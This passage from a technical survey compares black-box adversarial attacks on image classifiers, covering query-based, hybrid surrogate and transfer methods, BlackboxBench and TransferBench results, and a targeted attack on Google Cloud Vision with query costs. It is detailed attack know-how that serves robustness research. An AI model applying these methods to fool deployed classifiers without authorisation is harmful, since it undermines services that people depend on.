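| ImageNet, 0.0625 | 33.4% | 90.8% | not given |

SignHunter could use up to 5,000 queries per image on the first two networks and 1,000 on the third. Its successful attacks averaged 233 queries on MNIST and 569 on CIFAR-10.

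The CIFAR-10 result is the most useful because the best transfer attack there used an adversarially trained surrogate, which the attacks in Bhagoji and colleagues' tests did not. That transfer attack still fell 16 percentage points short of SignHunter. With 5,000 queries, SignHunter came within 3 points of the best white-box attack.

SignHunter raised the error rate of an ImageNet classifier that had gone through ensemble adversarial training from 26.7% to 40.6% after 20 queries. The transfer figure comes from an earlier paper that used a different sample of images, where the error rate on unaltered images was 24.2%, but the difference in samples is very unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points.

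### Queries, success and distortion

The next two tables compare the methods on Inception-v3. Most figures come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who reran Bandits after fixing a fault in how its code selected correctly classified images. The fix raised Bandits' untargeted success rates. The NES figures are from the original papers, and the L2 figures for SignHunter are from Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly. All means are calculated over successful attacks only.

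L-infinity distortion of at most 0.05:

| Attack | Untargeted, mean queries | Success | Targeted, mean queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 77.8% | 24,780 | 99.2% |
| Bandits, both priors | 957 | 96.6% | 25,341 | 92.5% |
| SignHunter | 471 | 99.0% | 8,814 | 98.9% |
| Square Attack | 197 | 99.7% | 4,584 | 100% |

L2 distortion of at most 5:

| Attack | Untargeted, mean queries | Success | Targeted, mean queries | Success |
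|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2,938 | 65.6% | not given | not given |
| Bandits, both priors | 1,486 | 90.2% | 20,489 | 75.5% |
| SignHunter | 1,986 | 77% | not given | not given |
| SimBA-DCT | 651 | 64.5% | 30,576 | 74.5% |
| Square Attack | 1,100 | 92.9% | 19,794 | 66.5% |

The untargeted attacks had a limit of 10,000 queries. For targeted attacks, the limit was 1 million queries for NES, 100,000 for the other L-infinity attacks and 60,000 for the L2 attacks.

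Under L-infinity, the Square Attack had the best success rate and the lowest mean query count in both columns. The L2 results are less clear. SignHunter did worse than Bandits under L2 because it changes every value by the same amount, and an L2 limit of 5 allows a change of only about 0.01 per value. SimBA-DCT had the lowest untargeted mean but failed on more than a third of the images. Its steps are perpendicular to each other, so later steps cannot undo a bad one, and it makes no more progress once the distortion reaches 5. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the images on which Bandits, SimBA-DCT and the Square Attack all succeeded, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647. In targeted L2 attacks, however, the Square Attack failed most often of the three.

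Some of the untargeted success at 0.05 did not require access to the scores. On VGG-16, the Square Attack's median was one query, so random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

Attacks after ZOO used fewer queries but also had larger distortion. ZOO's untargeted examples had an average L2 distortion of 1.20, while the later attacks could go up to 5. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because later benchmarks have rerun the methods under common conditions.

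### Why smaller budgets take more queries

The linear approximation explains how distortion and queries trade off. If a white-box attacker needs a distortion of D, an attacker with a budget of ε needs an alignment of D/ε. By the q/d result, that takes about

q = d · (D/ε)²

directions. Halving the budget quadruples the number of queries. The same rule holds roughly under L-infinity if the errors in the estimated signs are random.

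For Inception-v3, the white-box attack in the ZOO paper had an average L2 distortion of 0.37. With an ε of 5, the formula gives about 1,470 directions, which is close to the mean query counts for Bandits and the Square Attack. At ZOO's distortion of 1.20, it gives about 25,500, so allowing more distortion could account for a 17-fold reduction in queries. ZOO's untargeted attack could use up to 384,000 queries, 15 times the 25,500 from the formula. It used some of those extra queries to reduce distortion after the first success.

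Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran the untargeted Square Attack at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, about a third of the usual 0.05:

| Network | Mean queries at 0.05 | Mean queries at 4/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 31 | 424 | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 652 | 99.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 197 | 1,013 | 94.6% |

The formula predicts a tenfold increase, but the actual increases were about 14-fold, 9-fold and 5-fold. The 5-fold figure is probably too low, since the mean leaves out the 5.4% of images on which the attack ran out of queries, and the median on Inception-v3 rose 16-fold. Even at this budget, where the changes to the images are hard to see, an untargeted attack on these undefended networks rarely needed more than a few thousand queries.

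### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images, returns scores for only some of its labels. The number of labels returned varies by image, Google does not publish the full list of labels, and the scores need not sum to one. The missing scores are a serious obstacle to a targeted attack, because the attacker has no score to raise if the target label is not in the response.

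Ilyas and colleagues got round this by starting from a picture of the target class. They wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers "dog", so they began with a photograph of a dog and alternated two steps. In one, they moved the image as close to the skiing photograph as they could while keeping "dog" in the response. In the other, they used NES to raise the score for "dog" without moving the image further from that photograph. They continued until every pixel value was within 0.1 of its value in the skiing photograph.

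The final image looks like the skiers, but the service gave "dog" 91%, "dog like mammal" 87% and "snow" 84%. This was the first targeted attack on the service, and it showed that an attacker needs neither true probabilities nor a full list of classes. The paper shows a single image, so there is no success rate, and it doesn't report how many queries that image took. The distortion limit of 0.1 was twice the one used on ImageNet.

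In their tests on Inception-v3, an attacker who saw only the top class and its score succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as with all the scores. At the price Guo and colleagues quote for Google's service, $1.50 per 1,000 images, that many queries would cost about $74. When the attacker saw only the top label, without its score, the success rate was 90% on 100 images and the median rose to 2.7 million queries, more than 50 times as many.

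Guo and colleagues later attacked the same service with SimBA on 50 images. They had an easier goal, which was to remove the three labels that had originally ranked highest. At each step they lowered the highest score among those labels, and they succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, or $7.50 per image. A decision-based attack, which ignored the scores, succeeded on 25% with the same number of queries. Neither group tried a transfer attack on the same images, so these experiments show the value of scores on a commercial service but not how score-based attacks compare with transfer attacks.

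## Attacks that combine a surrogate with score queries

An attacker with a surrogate and access to the target's scores can use both. The surrogate's gradient requires no queries but gives only a rough direction for the attack. Score queries are more reliable, but an attack that uses them alone needs many. On undefended networks, a suitable surrogate can cut the number of queries by half or more, depending on how closely it resembles the target. However, a 2025 benchmark found that some combined attacks gain nothing from the scores.

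### The surrogate's gradient as a prior

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) builds on the random gradient-free method (RGF). RGF estimates the gradient of the target's loss f much as NES does, but with q random unit directions uᵢ and forward differences.

Their own version, prior-guided RGF (P-RGF), tilts every direction towards the surrogate's gradient. Let v be that gradient, scaled to length 1, and rᵢ a random unit vector at right angles to it. The directions are then

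uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the attacker simply follows the surrogate, and at 0 the attacker ignores it.

The best λ depends on the alignment a between v and the target's gradient g. The attacker doesn't know a but can estimate it, because it equals the slope of f along v divided by the length of g. One query gives the slope. For the length, the attacker measures slopes along S other random directions w. Each captures 1/d of the squared length on average, so

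‖g‖ ≈ √( (d/S) · Σ (slope along w)² )

Cheng and colleagues use ten directions and repeat the measurement only every ten steps, because the length changes slowly. The result is typically off by about a fifth, which is accurate enough to tell a useful surrogate from a useless one. If the slope along v is negative, the attacker reverses v.

Cheng and colleagues then derive the λ that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated gradient, allowing for any rescaling:

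λ = 0 if a² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)

λ = 1 if a² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)

and, between these limits,

λ = (1 − a²)(a²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2a²dq − a⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1)

The weight rises with the surrogate's alignment and falls as the attacker measures more directions. For Inception-v3 and the 50 directions used in the experiments, the formulas give these values:

| Surrogate's alignment | Best λ | Alignment of the estimate |
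|---|---|---|
| 0.0019 or less | 0 | 0.014 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 0.0192 or more | 1 | same as the surrogate's |

The attack gives no weight to a surrogate that is barely better than a random direction, so a poor surrogate does little harm beyond adding about two queries per step to detect it. An alignment of only 0.0192 is enough for the attacker to follow the surrogate alone and skip the 50 queries for that step. The average alignments that Liu and colleagues measured between ImageNet networks, 0.01 to 0.04, lie on both sides of this threshold.

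P-RGF could use its queries more efficiently, because its tilted directions overlap and it measures the slope along v repeatedly. In the linear approximation, an attacker who measured that slope once and drew the other directions at right angles to v would get a squared alignment of about a² + q/d. For a surrogate with an alignment of 0.01, this is 0.017, compared with 0.015 for P-RGF.

The best weight λ also changes during an attack. On Inception-v3, the surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start and became less useful as the image changed, so the average λ fell. The combined estimate stayed better aligned with the target's gradient than the surrogate's gradient was.

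### What the prior saves

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Their L2 limit was √(0.001d), or about 16.4 for Inception-v3. This is more than three times the limit of 5 in the earlier comparisons of score-based attacks, so the query counts can't be compared with the counts there. The attacks in the last two rows of the table use enlarged 50 by 50 colour images as random directions. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

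| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF, no surrogate | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 673 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, λ fixed at 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| P-RGF, best λ | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| RGF, enlarged directions | 99.1%, 910 | 100.0%, 372 | 99.7%, 429 |
| P-RGF, enlarged directions, best λ | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

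With the best λ, the surrogate reduced the mean number of queries by 43% on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50, the target most like the surrogate. A fixed λ gave a much smaller reduction. Success rates hardly changed, because RGF alone already succeeded on nearly every image. With enlarged directions, which need fewer queries even without the surrogate, the surrogate reduced the mean by 29% to 46%.

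The surrogate raised success rates considerably against some defences. When the target compressed each image as a JPEG first, RGF succeeded on 41.5% of images and P-RGF, which uses the surrogate, on 61.4%. When the target randomly resized and padded each image, the rates were 19.5% and 60.4%. The random resizing and padding make the scores vary from query to query, which can obscure the small score differences that RGF relies on. The surrogate's gradient is free of this variation. Against a network that removes noise from the image before classifying it, the surrogate raised the success rate only from 50.3% to 51.4%.

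These experiments measure the effect of adding a surrogate to a query-based attack. They include no pure transfer attack, so they don't show how much queries help compared with using the surrogate alone. They also cover only untargeted attacks. In a later comparison with a limit of 500 queries, P-RGF almost never made the classifier predict a chosen class.

### Starting from a failed transfer

A surrogate can also supply the starting point for a score-based search. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack in which the attacker runs a white-box attack on several surrogates and submits the result to the target. If it succeeds, the attack ends after one query. Otherwise, the attacker starts a score-based search from the failed example instead of the original image, still keeping every pixel value within ε of the original. Suya and colleagues expected failed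 examples to be closer to the chosen class than the original images are.

Attacks that combine a surrogate with score queries assume that the attacker already has surrogates for the same task, or enough similar data to train them. The table gives results with two score-based methods, NES and AutoZOOM. The attacks on ordinary networks targeted the least likely class, and those on the adversarially trained network were untargeted. Queries per success include the queries spent on failed attacks.

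| Target and search method | Success of transfer alone | Success, from original / from transferred example | Queries per success, from original / from transferred example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% / 98.9% | 1,610 / 282 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 77.5% / 89.2% | 3,284 / 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% / 98.2% | 1,203 / 276 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 98.8% / 99.8% | 1,091 / 340 |
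| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% / 98.0% | 44,354 / 30,089 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 100% / 100% | 18,797 / 14,430 |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 64.3% / 65.3% | 2,632 / 2,532 |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10, NES | 10.1% | 38.1% / 38.0% | 7,371 / 7,317 |

Part of the reduction in queries comes from examples that transfer, but starting an attack from examples that failed to transfer also helped. On the MNIST images where transfer failed, AutoZOOM needed 3,248 queries per success when it started from the original image and 770 when it started from the failed example. On ImageNet, where transfer almost always failed, AutoZOOM needed 32% fewer queries in total and NES needed 23% fewer. Suya and colleagues give a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, but the averages are well above that, so the actual limit must have been higher.

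Transfer alone used few queries but failed on more than a third of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker needed many more queries for those. *Making Targeted Black-box Evasion Attacks Effective and Efficient* (2019) also reports a trade-off between query efficiency and effectiveness in targeted attacks that use substitutes.

The hybrid attack gained almost nothing on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network until Suya and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates. These raised transfer success from 10.1% to 40.7% and the saving in queries with NES from 0.7% to 32.1%. Against the ordinary network, the same surrogates lowered transfer success from 63.6% to 18.4%. Suya and colleagues tried all 31 combinations of their five surrogates, and none transferred well to both networks.

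An attacker who needs to fool the classifier on only some of the images can save further queries by attacking the most promising ones first. When the goal was ten successes out of 100 ImageNet images, a well-chosen order took over 70% fewer queries than a random one.

Suya and colleagues chose not to use the surrogates' gradients in the search because, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they were almost at right angles to the target's gradients. This is compatible with P-RGF's success on ImageNet, where images are larger. By the formula a²d, a surrogate with an alignment of 0.03 is as useful as about 241 random directions on an Inception-v3 image, but less useful than one on an MNIST image, which has only 784 values. On small images, a few queries give a better direction than such a surrogate.

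### Retraining or reweighting the surrogates

The attacker can also use the target's answers to improve the surrogate during the attack. LeBA (2020) combines a score-based search with a surrogate that it keeps updating this way. Suya and colleagues tried retraining their surrogates on the images and labels from earlier searches. This helped considerably against an adversarially trained MNIST network, but they concluded that only the transferred starting points were useful in general. Cai, Song and colleagues say in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) that updating surrogates from query feedback, as LeBA and similar methods do, brings only very slight improvements.

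In their own method, BASES, the surrogates stay fixed and the attacker searches over the weight of each one. Given weights w₁ to w_N that add up to 1, a white-box attack looks for the altered image x′ within the perturbation budget that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(x′)

where Lᵢ measures how far surrogate i is from giving the chosen class. The attacker starts with equal weights and submits the resulting image. If it fails, the attacker raises one weight and lowers it again by the same amount below its starting value, crafts a new image for each case, submits both, and keeps the weights that bring the target closer to the chosen class. The attacker then moves on to the next weight. With 20 surrogates, the search covers only 20 numbers instead of hundreds of thousands.

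The table compares BASES with two other attacks that use surrogates, on 1,000 ImageNet-like images at an L-infinity budget of 16/255. In TREMBA, the attacker searches over the 1,568 input values of a network trained to produce adversarial changes. In GFCS, the attacker tries the surrogates' gradients as search directions and switches to other directions if those fail. BASES was limited to 50 queries per image, and the other two were limited to 500.

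| Target | BASES, targeted | GFCS, targeted | TREMBA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9%, 3.0 queries | 89.1%, 101 queries | 89.2%, 92 queries |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4%, 1.8 queries | 95.2%, 76 queries | 90.5%, 70 queries |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7%, 1.8 queries | 92.9%, 86 queries | 85.1%, 100 queries |

In untargeted attacks, BASES succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with an average of 1.2 queries, while P-RGF succeeded on about 93% with roughly 160 queries. Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, changing the top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries and a perturbation budget of 12/255. Guo and colleagues' harder attack on the same service had a limit of 5,000 queries.

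BASES needs few queries because it relies mainly on its surrogates to craft each image. All 20 surrogates were ImageNet classifiers, and each target in the table had at least one closely related model among them: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. Targeted attacks on all three were much harder with only four surrogates. The method uses fewer queries but more computation, taking about 18 seconds on one graphics card to craft each image with 20 surrogates.

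How much the scores contributed is unclear. On VGG-19, the first image, crafted with equal weights, succeeded 54% of the time, and success rose to 96% after 50 queries. But Cai and colleagues also submitted the series of images crafted during a search against VGG-19 to six other networks, one after another, checking only whether each image worked. Success reached nearly 100% on five of the networks. On the sixth, a large vision transformer unlike most of the surrogates, it rose from 18% on the first image to 63% by the end. Several attempts can therefore greatly improve targeted transfer even when the attacker ignores the target's scores.

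### Whether the scores are needed

Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *TransferBench* that earlier evaluations of ensemble attacks favoured the attacker, because the surrogates resembled the targets and the targets were weakly defended. Those evaluations also did not show whether the attacker needed to query the target to refine the attack. Djilani and colleagues similarly say that researchers have tested recent black-box attacks mainly against weak defences.

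Brau and colleagues' benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 target models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with the same query budgets throughout. It includes eight published attacks that use the target's outputs, among them Suya and colleagues' hybrid attack, GFCS and BASES. Most of these originally used three or four surrogates, while BASES used 20. The benchmark compares them with attacks that make no queries and with a "naïve average", which gives every surrogate the same fixed weight.

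*TransferBench* has 17 settings, built from three kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | Surrogates and target |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Similar architectures |
| Heterogeneous | Different families of architecture |
| Robust | Similar architectures, but a target trained to resist attacks |

Brau and colleagues found that attacks transferred well when the surrogates were similar to the target model, but success fell sharply when the surrogates came from other families. They attribute most of the reported gains to this similarity and little to the design of the attacks. With mismatched surrogates, the published attacks did worse than the baselines.

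Using the target's answers to adjust the surrogates' weights did not help either. An attacker who kept the weights equal and queried the target only to check for success did better. The paper's abstract reports "little to no" benefit from adjusting the weights, and according to the accompanying poster, doing so never beat the naïve average. This fits the results from BASES on other networks, where a prepared series of images worked well without any scores. The rise from 54% to 96% on VGG-19 compares one attempt with up to 50, so it reflects both better weights and more attempts.

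The finding concerns attacks designed to succeed with very few queries, and it doesn't necessarily apply to longer searches. When the attacker adjusts ensemble weights, every adversarial image is still computed from the surrogates, so the attacker can't find a direction that none of them supplies. NES and P-RGF also test random directions by querying the target, so with enough queries they can correct the surrogate's errors.

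This difference matters most for robust targets, which Brau and colleagues describe as an open problem for the attacks they tested. SignHunter, which uses scores but no surrogate, clearly beat the best transfer attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The hybrid attack also needed fewer queries on such a network when its surrogates were adversarially trained. Surrogates can therefore help against robust targets, but reweighting them with a few queries is a poor substitute for a proper search.

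### A guarantee from a distilled surrogate

None of these attacks is certain to succeed. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, propose a transfer attack that comes with a proof of success under certain assumptions. The attacker trains a new substitute model for each image, a process called distillation. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes 10,000 images from a held-out part of the dataset, selects the 299 closest to the image under attack, and has the target classify them. These and the original image form the surrogate's first training set.
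2. The attacker trains the surrogate and runs a white-box attack on it within the budget ε.
3. The attacker submits the result to the target. If the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise the attacker adds the failed example and the target's answer to the training set. The next search must stay close to the failed example, within t times the distance between the last two examples, where t is slightly below 1. The attacker then returns to step 2.

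The proof makes three assumptions about the surrogate. First, it agrees with the target on every training image, and its highest score exceeds the next by more than 2c. Second, changing every pixel value by at most r changes none of its scores by more than γr. Third, the white-box attack on it succeeds in every round, even as the search region shrinks.

After k rounds, successive examples are at most tᵏε apart. Once this distance is below c/γ, moving from one example to the next changes each of the surrogate's scores by less than c, so the surrogate gives both examples the same label. It has learned the target's label for the earlier example, and by assumption its label for the new one is wrong. The target must therefore have misclassified the earlier example. This happens after about

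ln(εγ/c) / ln(1/t)

rounds at the latest.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption about the white-box attack. Suppose the target classified the last example correctly and the search region has shrunk below c/γ. The surrogate then gives the correct label everywhere in the region, so a white-box attack on it cannot succeed. The proof establishes that by this point either the attacker has fooled the target or the attack on the surrogate has failed. A stronger guarantee is impossible because some targets have no adversarial example within ε. Chistyakova and Pautov say that the assumptions can be checked in practice, and they leave weakening the white-box assumption to future work.

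The bound is also too loose for the experiments. On ImageNet, the attacker had 500 queries per image and used 300 on the first training set, which left enough for 20 rounds of ten examples each. With Chistyakova and Pautov's settings of t = 0.99 and ε = 0.125, the bound could apply within 20 rounds only if γ were below 5, even if the surrogate gave its answers a score of 100%. In the bagel example, a change of 0.008 per pixel value turned a 97% score into a wrong answer, which implies a γ of about 60. With that γ and a c of 0.4, the bound is 292 rounds.

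The new method succeeded on all 100 test images against each target, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B. With access to the scores, the Square Attack succeeded on 98% of the ImageNet images against ResNet-50 but only 26% against ViT-B. The Square Attack's changes were about twice as large under L-infinity, but this comparison favours the new method. The Square Attack uses its whole distortion budget by design, while the new method uses leftover queries to look for a smaller change.

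The published distances are probably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would double them. The average for ViT-B is 0.144, above the stated limit of 0.125, and the Square Attack is listed at 0.250 although it ran with a limit of 32/255, or 0.125. Chistyakova and Pautov did not test adversarially trained targets, where the white-box attack on a faithful surrogate is most likely to fail.

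## BlackboxBench and the evidence from large benchmarks

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose the attacks to compare it with, the images and the target networks. Large benchmarks run many attacks under the same settings, which makes it easier to tell a real improvement from the effect of a favourable test. BlackboxBench, which Zheng and colleagues first released in 2023 and published in 2025, covers both score-based and transfer attacks. Its results show that success depends strongly on the perturbation budget. BlackboxBench tested the two kinds of attack differently, so its results can't show which is better. Newer tests show that transfer attacks have improved greatly since 2017, especially untargeted ones.

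### The tests in BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench includes 16 score-based, 13 decision-based and 30 transfer attacks, which date from 2017 to 2023. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations, including 13,332 of transfer attacks and 988 of score-based attacks. Each evaluation tested one attack against one target on one dataset. The attack was either untargeted or targeted, with an L-infinity or L2 limit.

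On CIFAR-10, all attacks used the 10,000 test images. The ImageNet tests differed more:

| ImageNet tests | Score-based | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 from the validation set, one per class | 1,000 from a 2017 attack competition |
| Targets in the main results | ResNet-50 | Average over 17 networks |
| Untargeted limits | L-infinity 0.03, L2 3 | L-infinity 0.03, L2 3 |
| Targeted limits | L-infinity 0.03, L2 3 | L-infinity 0.06, L2 6 |
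| Queries while crafting | Up to 10,000 untargeted, 100,000 targeted | None |

For score-based attacks, the benchmark gives the success rate and the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. For transfer attacks, it gives the success rate averaged over the targets.

MCG was the best score-based attack, followed closely by P-RGF. Both use surrogate models. In MCG, the attacker trains a network to generate adversarial changes, uses the target's outputs to adapt that network and a surrogate, and passes the results to an ordinary score-based attack. Among the attacks that use only queries, the Square Attack and SignHunter did best. Among transfer attacks, SIA did best in the untargeted tests and the Bayesian Attack did best in the targeted ones.

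### How success changes with the budget

At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, no untargeted score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and all the other score-based attacks succeeded on 100%.

In the linear approximation, the number of queries is proportional to the inverse square of the budget, so reducing the budget from 0.03 to 1/255 multiplies the number of queries by about 59. An attack that takes 200 queries at 0.03 would then need nearly 12,000 at 1/255, more than the benchmark's usual limit of 10,000. Some images may also have no adversarial example within 1/255, and a white-box attack at the same budget would show how many. NES failed on about a fifth of images in earlier untargeted tests with the same query limit, so it probably runs out of queries even when the budget is large.

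Zheng and colleagues write that four attacks with surrogates (CG-Attack, BASES, P-RGF and MCG) did better than the others at every budget. But at 1/255, the Square Attack matched MCG's 31% without a surrogate. Surrogates therefore seem to help more by saving queries than by making very small changes work.

Perturbation budgets for transfer attacks ranged from 0.01 to 0.08. Success rose with the budget for every method, and at a similar rate for most of them. The exceptions were FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA, which did very well at large budgets but whose success fell more than that of the other methods at small ones.

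Zheng and colleagues attribute this to what these four attacks change. Most attacks raise the surrogate's loss by any available means, which may only move the image into a neighbouring class. At a budget of 0.01, one such attack, LGV, changed the label of a photograph from "dam" to "groyne", a similar structure. The four exceptions are designed to remove the features of the original class or replace them with those of another. At 0.01, the target still recognised the dam under these attacks. As the budget grew, IAA changed the label to "jellyfish" and then "bubble", and bubble-like patterns appeared in the image.

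The highest untargeted transfer result came from combining methods. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of methods at a perturbation budget of 0.03. The best pair, SIA with an ensemble of five surrogates, had an average success rate of 78.5% across the 17 target models.

That average covers very different targets. Five of the 17 were the surrogates themselves, so the attack on them was partly white-box. If it always fooled those five, its average on the other 12 was 69.5%. Three of the 12 were adversarially trained networks, which misclassify 24% to 36% of ImageNet's validation images without any attack. If the attack added nothing to those error rates, it fooled the remaining nine about 83% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that a good transfer attack at this budget fools most undefended networks on most images.

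### What made transfer attacks stronger

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. In most of their tests, the attacker had one surrogate, ResNet-50, and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Their published averages include the surrogate and five defences. The averages in this table cover only the other seven ordinary networks, three convolutional and four transformers. The last column shows results for ViT, the transformer that was the hardest of the seven to fool.

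| Attack | Main technique | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Seven other networks | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One large step | 49.2% | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 19.6% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| MEF | Flat regions of the loss | 99.3% | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| DIM | Random resizing | 98.7% | 50.9% | 27.5% |
| SIA | Different changes to each block | 99.4% | 81.0% | 50.0% |
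| OPS | Many transformations plus random noise | 99.8% | 96.5% | 90.6% |
| FIA | Feature-level loss | 98.0% | 39.4% | 12.6% |
| BFA | Refined feature-level loss | 98.4% | 80.7% | 52.7% |
| DRA | Tuned surrogate | 94.3% | 88.2% | 75.3% |

The first two rows show that the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) fools the surrogate twice as often as the single-step version but fools other networks less often. The extra steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. The later methods all try to avoid this problem without learning anything about the target.

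**Momentum.** MI-FGSM keeps a running total g of the surrogate's gradients and moves the image in the direction of its signs:

g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x ← clip(x + α · sign(g))

Here L is the loss, α is the step size and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. Directions that persist from step to step build up in g, while those that appear at only one point tend to cancel. In untargeted tests by Zheng and colleagues, momentum attacks worked best with ten steps and got worse with 50 or more, because old gradients came to dominate the total. Using a smaller step size largely solved the problem.

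Later methods also look for flat regions, where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly. RAP, for example, chooses the altered image x′ that maximises the lowest loss nearby:

max over x′ of ( min over n of L(x′ + n) )

where n is a small extra change. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, an example on a narrow peak will probably miss the target's peak, but one on a broad plateau will still work. MEF applies the same idea more efficiently.

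Data augmentation stops a network from memorising its training images, and it can also stop an attack from fitting one surrogate too closely. In DIM, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. In SIA, the attacker cuts the image into blocks, applies a different random transformation to each, and averages the gradients over several such copies. The adversarial change then has to work on many versions of the image, so it relies less on how the surrogate processes the original. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations of the image. Averaging over copies takes more computation, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much.

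**Feature-level losses.** Different networks tend to have more in common in their middle layers than in their final scores. FIA therefore alters the image to minimise a weighted sum of the features in a middle layer:

Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(x′)

Each weight wᵢ is the slope of the surrogate's output with respect to feature i, averaged over copies of the image with random parts masked. Averaging picks out features that belong to the object and matter however the image is masked. Minimising the weighted sum suppresses features that support the correct answer and strengthens those that count against it. BFA doubled FIA's average success by improving the weights, trying to separate features that matter only to the surrogate from those that other networks share.

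The attacker can also retrain the surrogate to make its gradients more useful. DRA retrains it so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images. Moving an image along these gradients makes it less typical of its class, which should mislead any accurate classifier. LGV continues training with a high learning rate, saves the network at many points and attacks the saved versions in turn. The Bayesian Attack estimates a distribution of plausible weights and samples networks from it. The last two methods give the attacker many related surrogates without training each from scratch.

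Using an ensemble of different networks as surrogates is an older idea that still helps. When Wang and colleagues ran MI-FGSM on four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone, its average success rate on the four transformers rose from 22.8% to 54.4%. Sampling extra versions of the surrogates with a Bayesian method raised it to 71%.

On the same four transformers, the four adaptive methods that Wang and colleagues name averaged between 39.7% and 55.3%, at best a point above giving every surrogate equal weight. These figures hardly support their conclusion that equal weighting is suboptimal and that adaptive methods do better. *TransferBench* similarly found that adjusting the weights brings little or no benefit.

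With these techniques combined, untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255 succeed almost as often on other ordinary networks as on the surrogate. Part of this success may come from the damage that such large perturbations do to the image. The gains are smaller on adversarially trained networks.

### Targeted transfer

Damage to the picture would rarely produce one chosen class out of 1,000, so targeted success is better evidence that an attack exploits something the networks share. Targeted results are also much more uneven. OPS fooled the seven networks 96.5% of the time in untargeted attacks but produced the chosen class only 23.7% of the time in targeted ones.

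L2T, which learns a good combination of image transformations at each step, had the best targeted result in the tests by Wang and colleagues. It averaged 77.6% on the seven networks, ranging from 41.5% on ViT to 93.6% on Visformer. The Everywhere Attack, which aims for the chosen class in many parts of the image at once, averaged 54.0%. Wang and colleagues call the Everywhere Attack the state of the art among methods designed for targeted attacks, but L2T, an untargeted method they adapted, did better on all seven networks.

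A decade ago, Liu and colleagues used a single surrogate and got the target model to predict the chosen class at most 5% of the time, even with large perturbations. Targeted transfer between undefended networks is no longer rare, but it is still much less reliable than untargeted transfer.

### Which surrogate suits which target

Zheng and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer best between networks with similar designs. They used 12 networks, three from each of two convolutional families (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformer families (ViT and Swin). Attacks transferred well within each family, but between families the results depended on the pair. Outside its own family, ResNet's best match was ConvNeXt, but attacks also transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin, which work quite differently.

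They propose comparing the changes that fool each network. For every network, they train a generative model of its adversarial changes δ to an image x. They then draw 100,000 changes from the surrogate's model and compute

D = average of log( P_surrogate(δ | x) / P_target(δ | x) )

D is small if changes that are likely to fool the surrogate are also likely to fool the target. Rescaling D gives a measure called adversarial divergence, which was lower for surrogate-target pairs with better transfer.

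This explains the loss of transferability more directly than architecture does, and it does not depend on the gradient at a single point. But a pure transfer attacker can't use it to choose a surrogate, because fitting the target's model requires the target's scores on many altered images.

### Weak comparisons among transfer attacks

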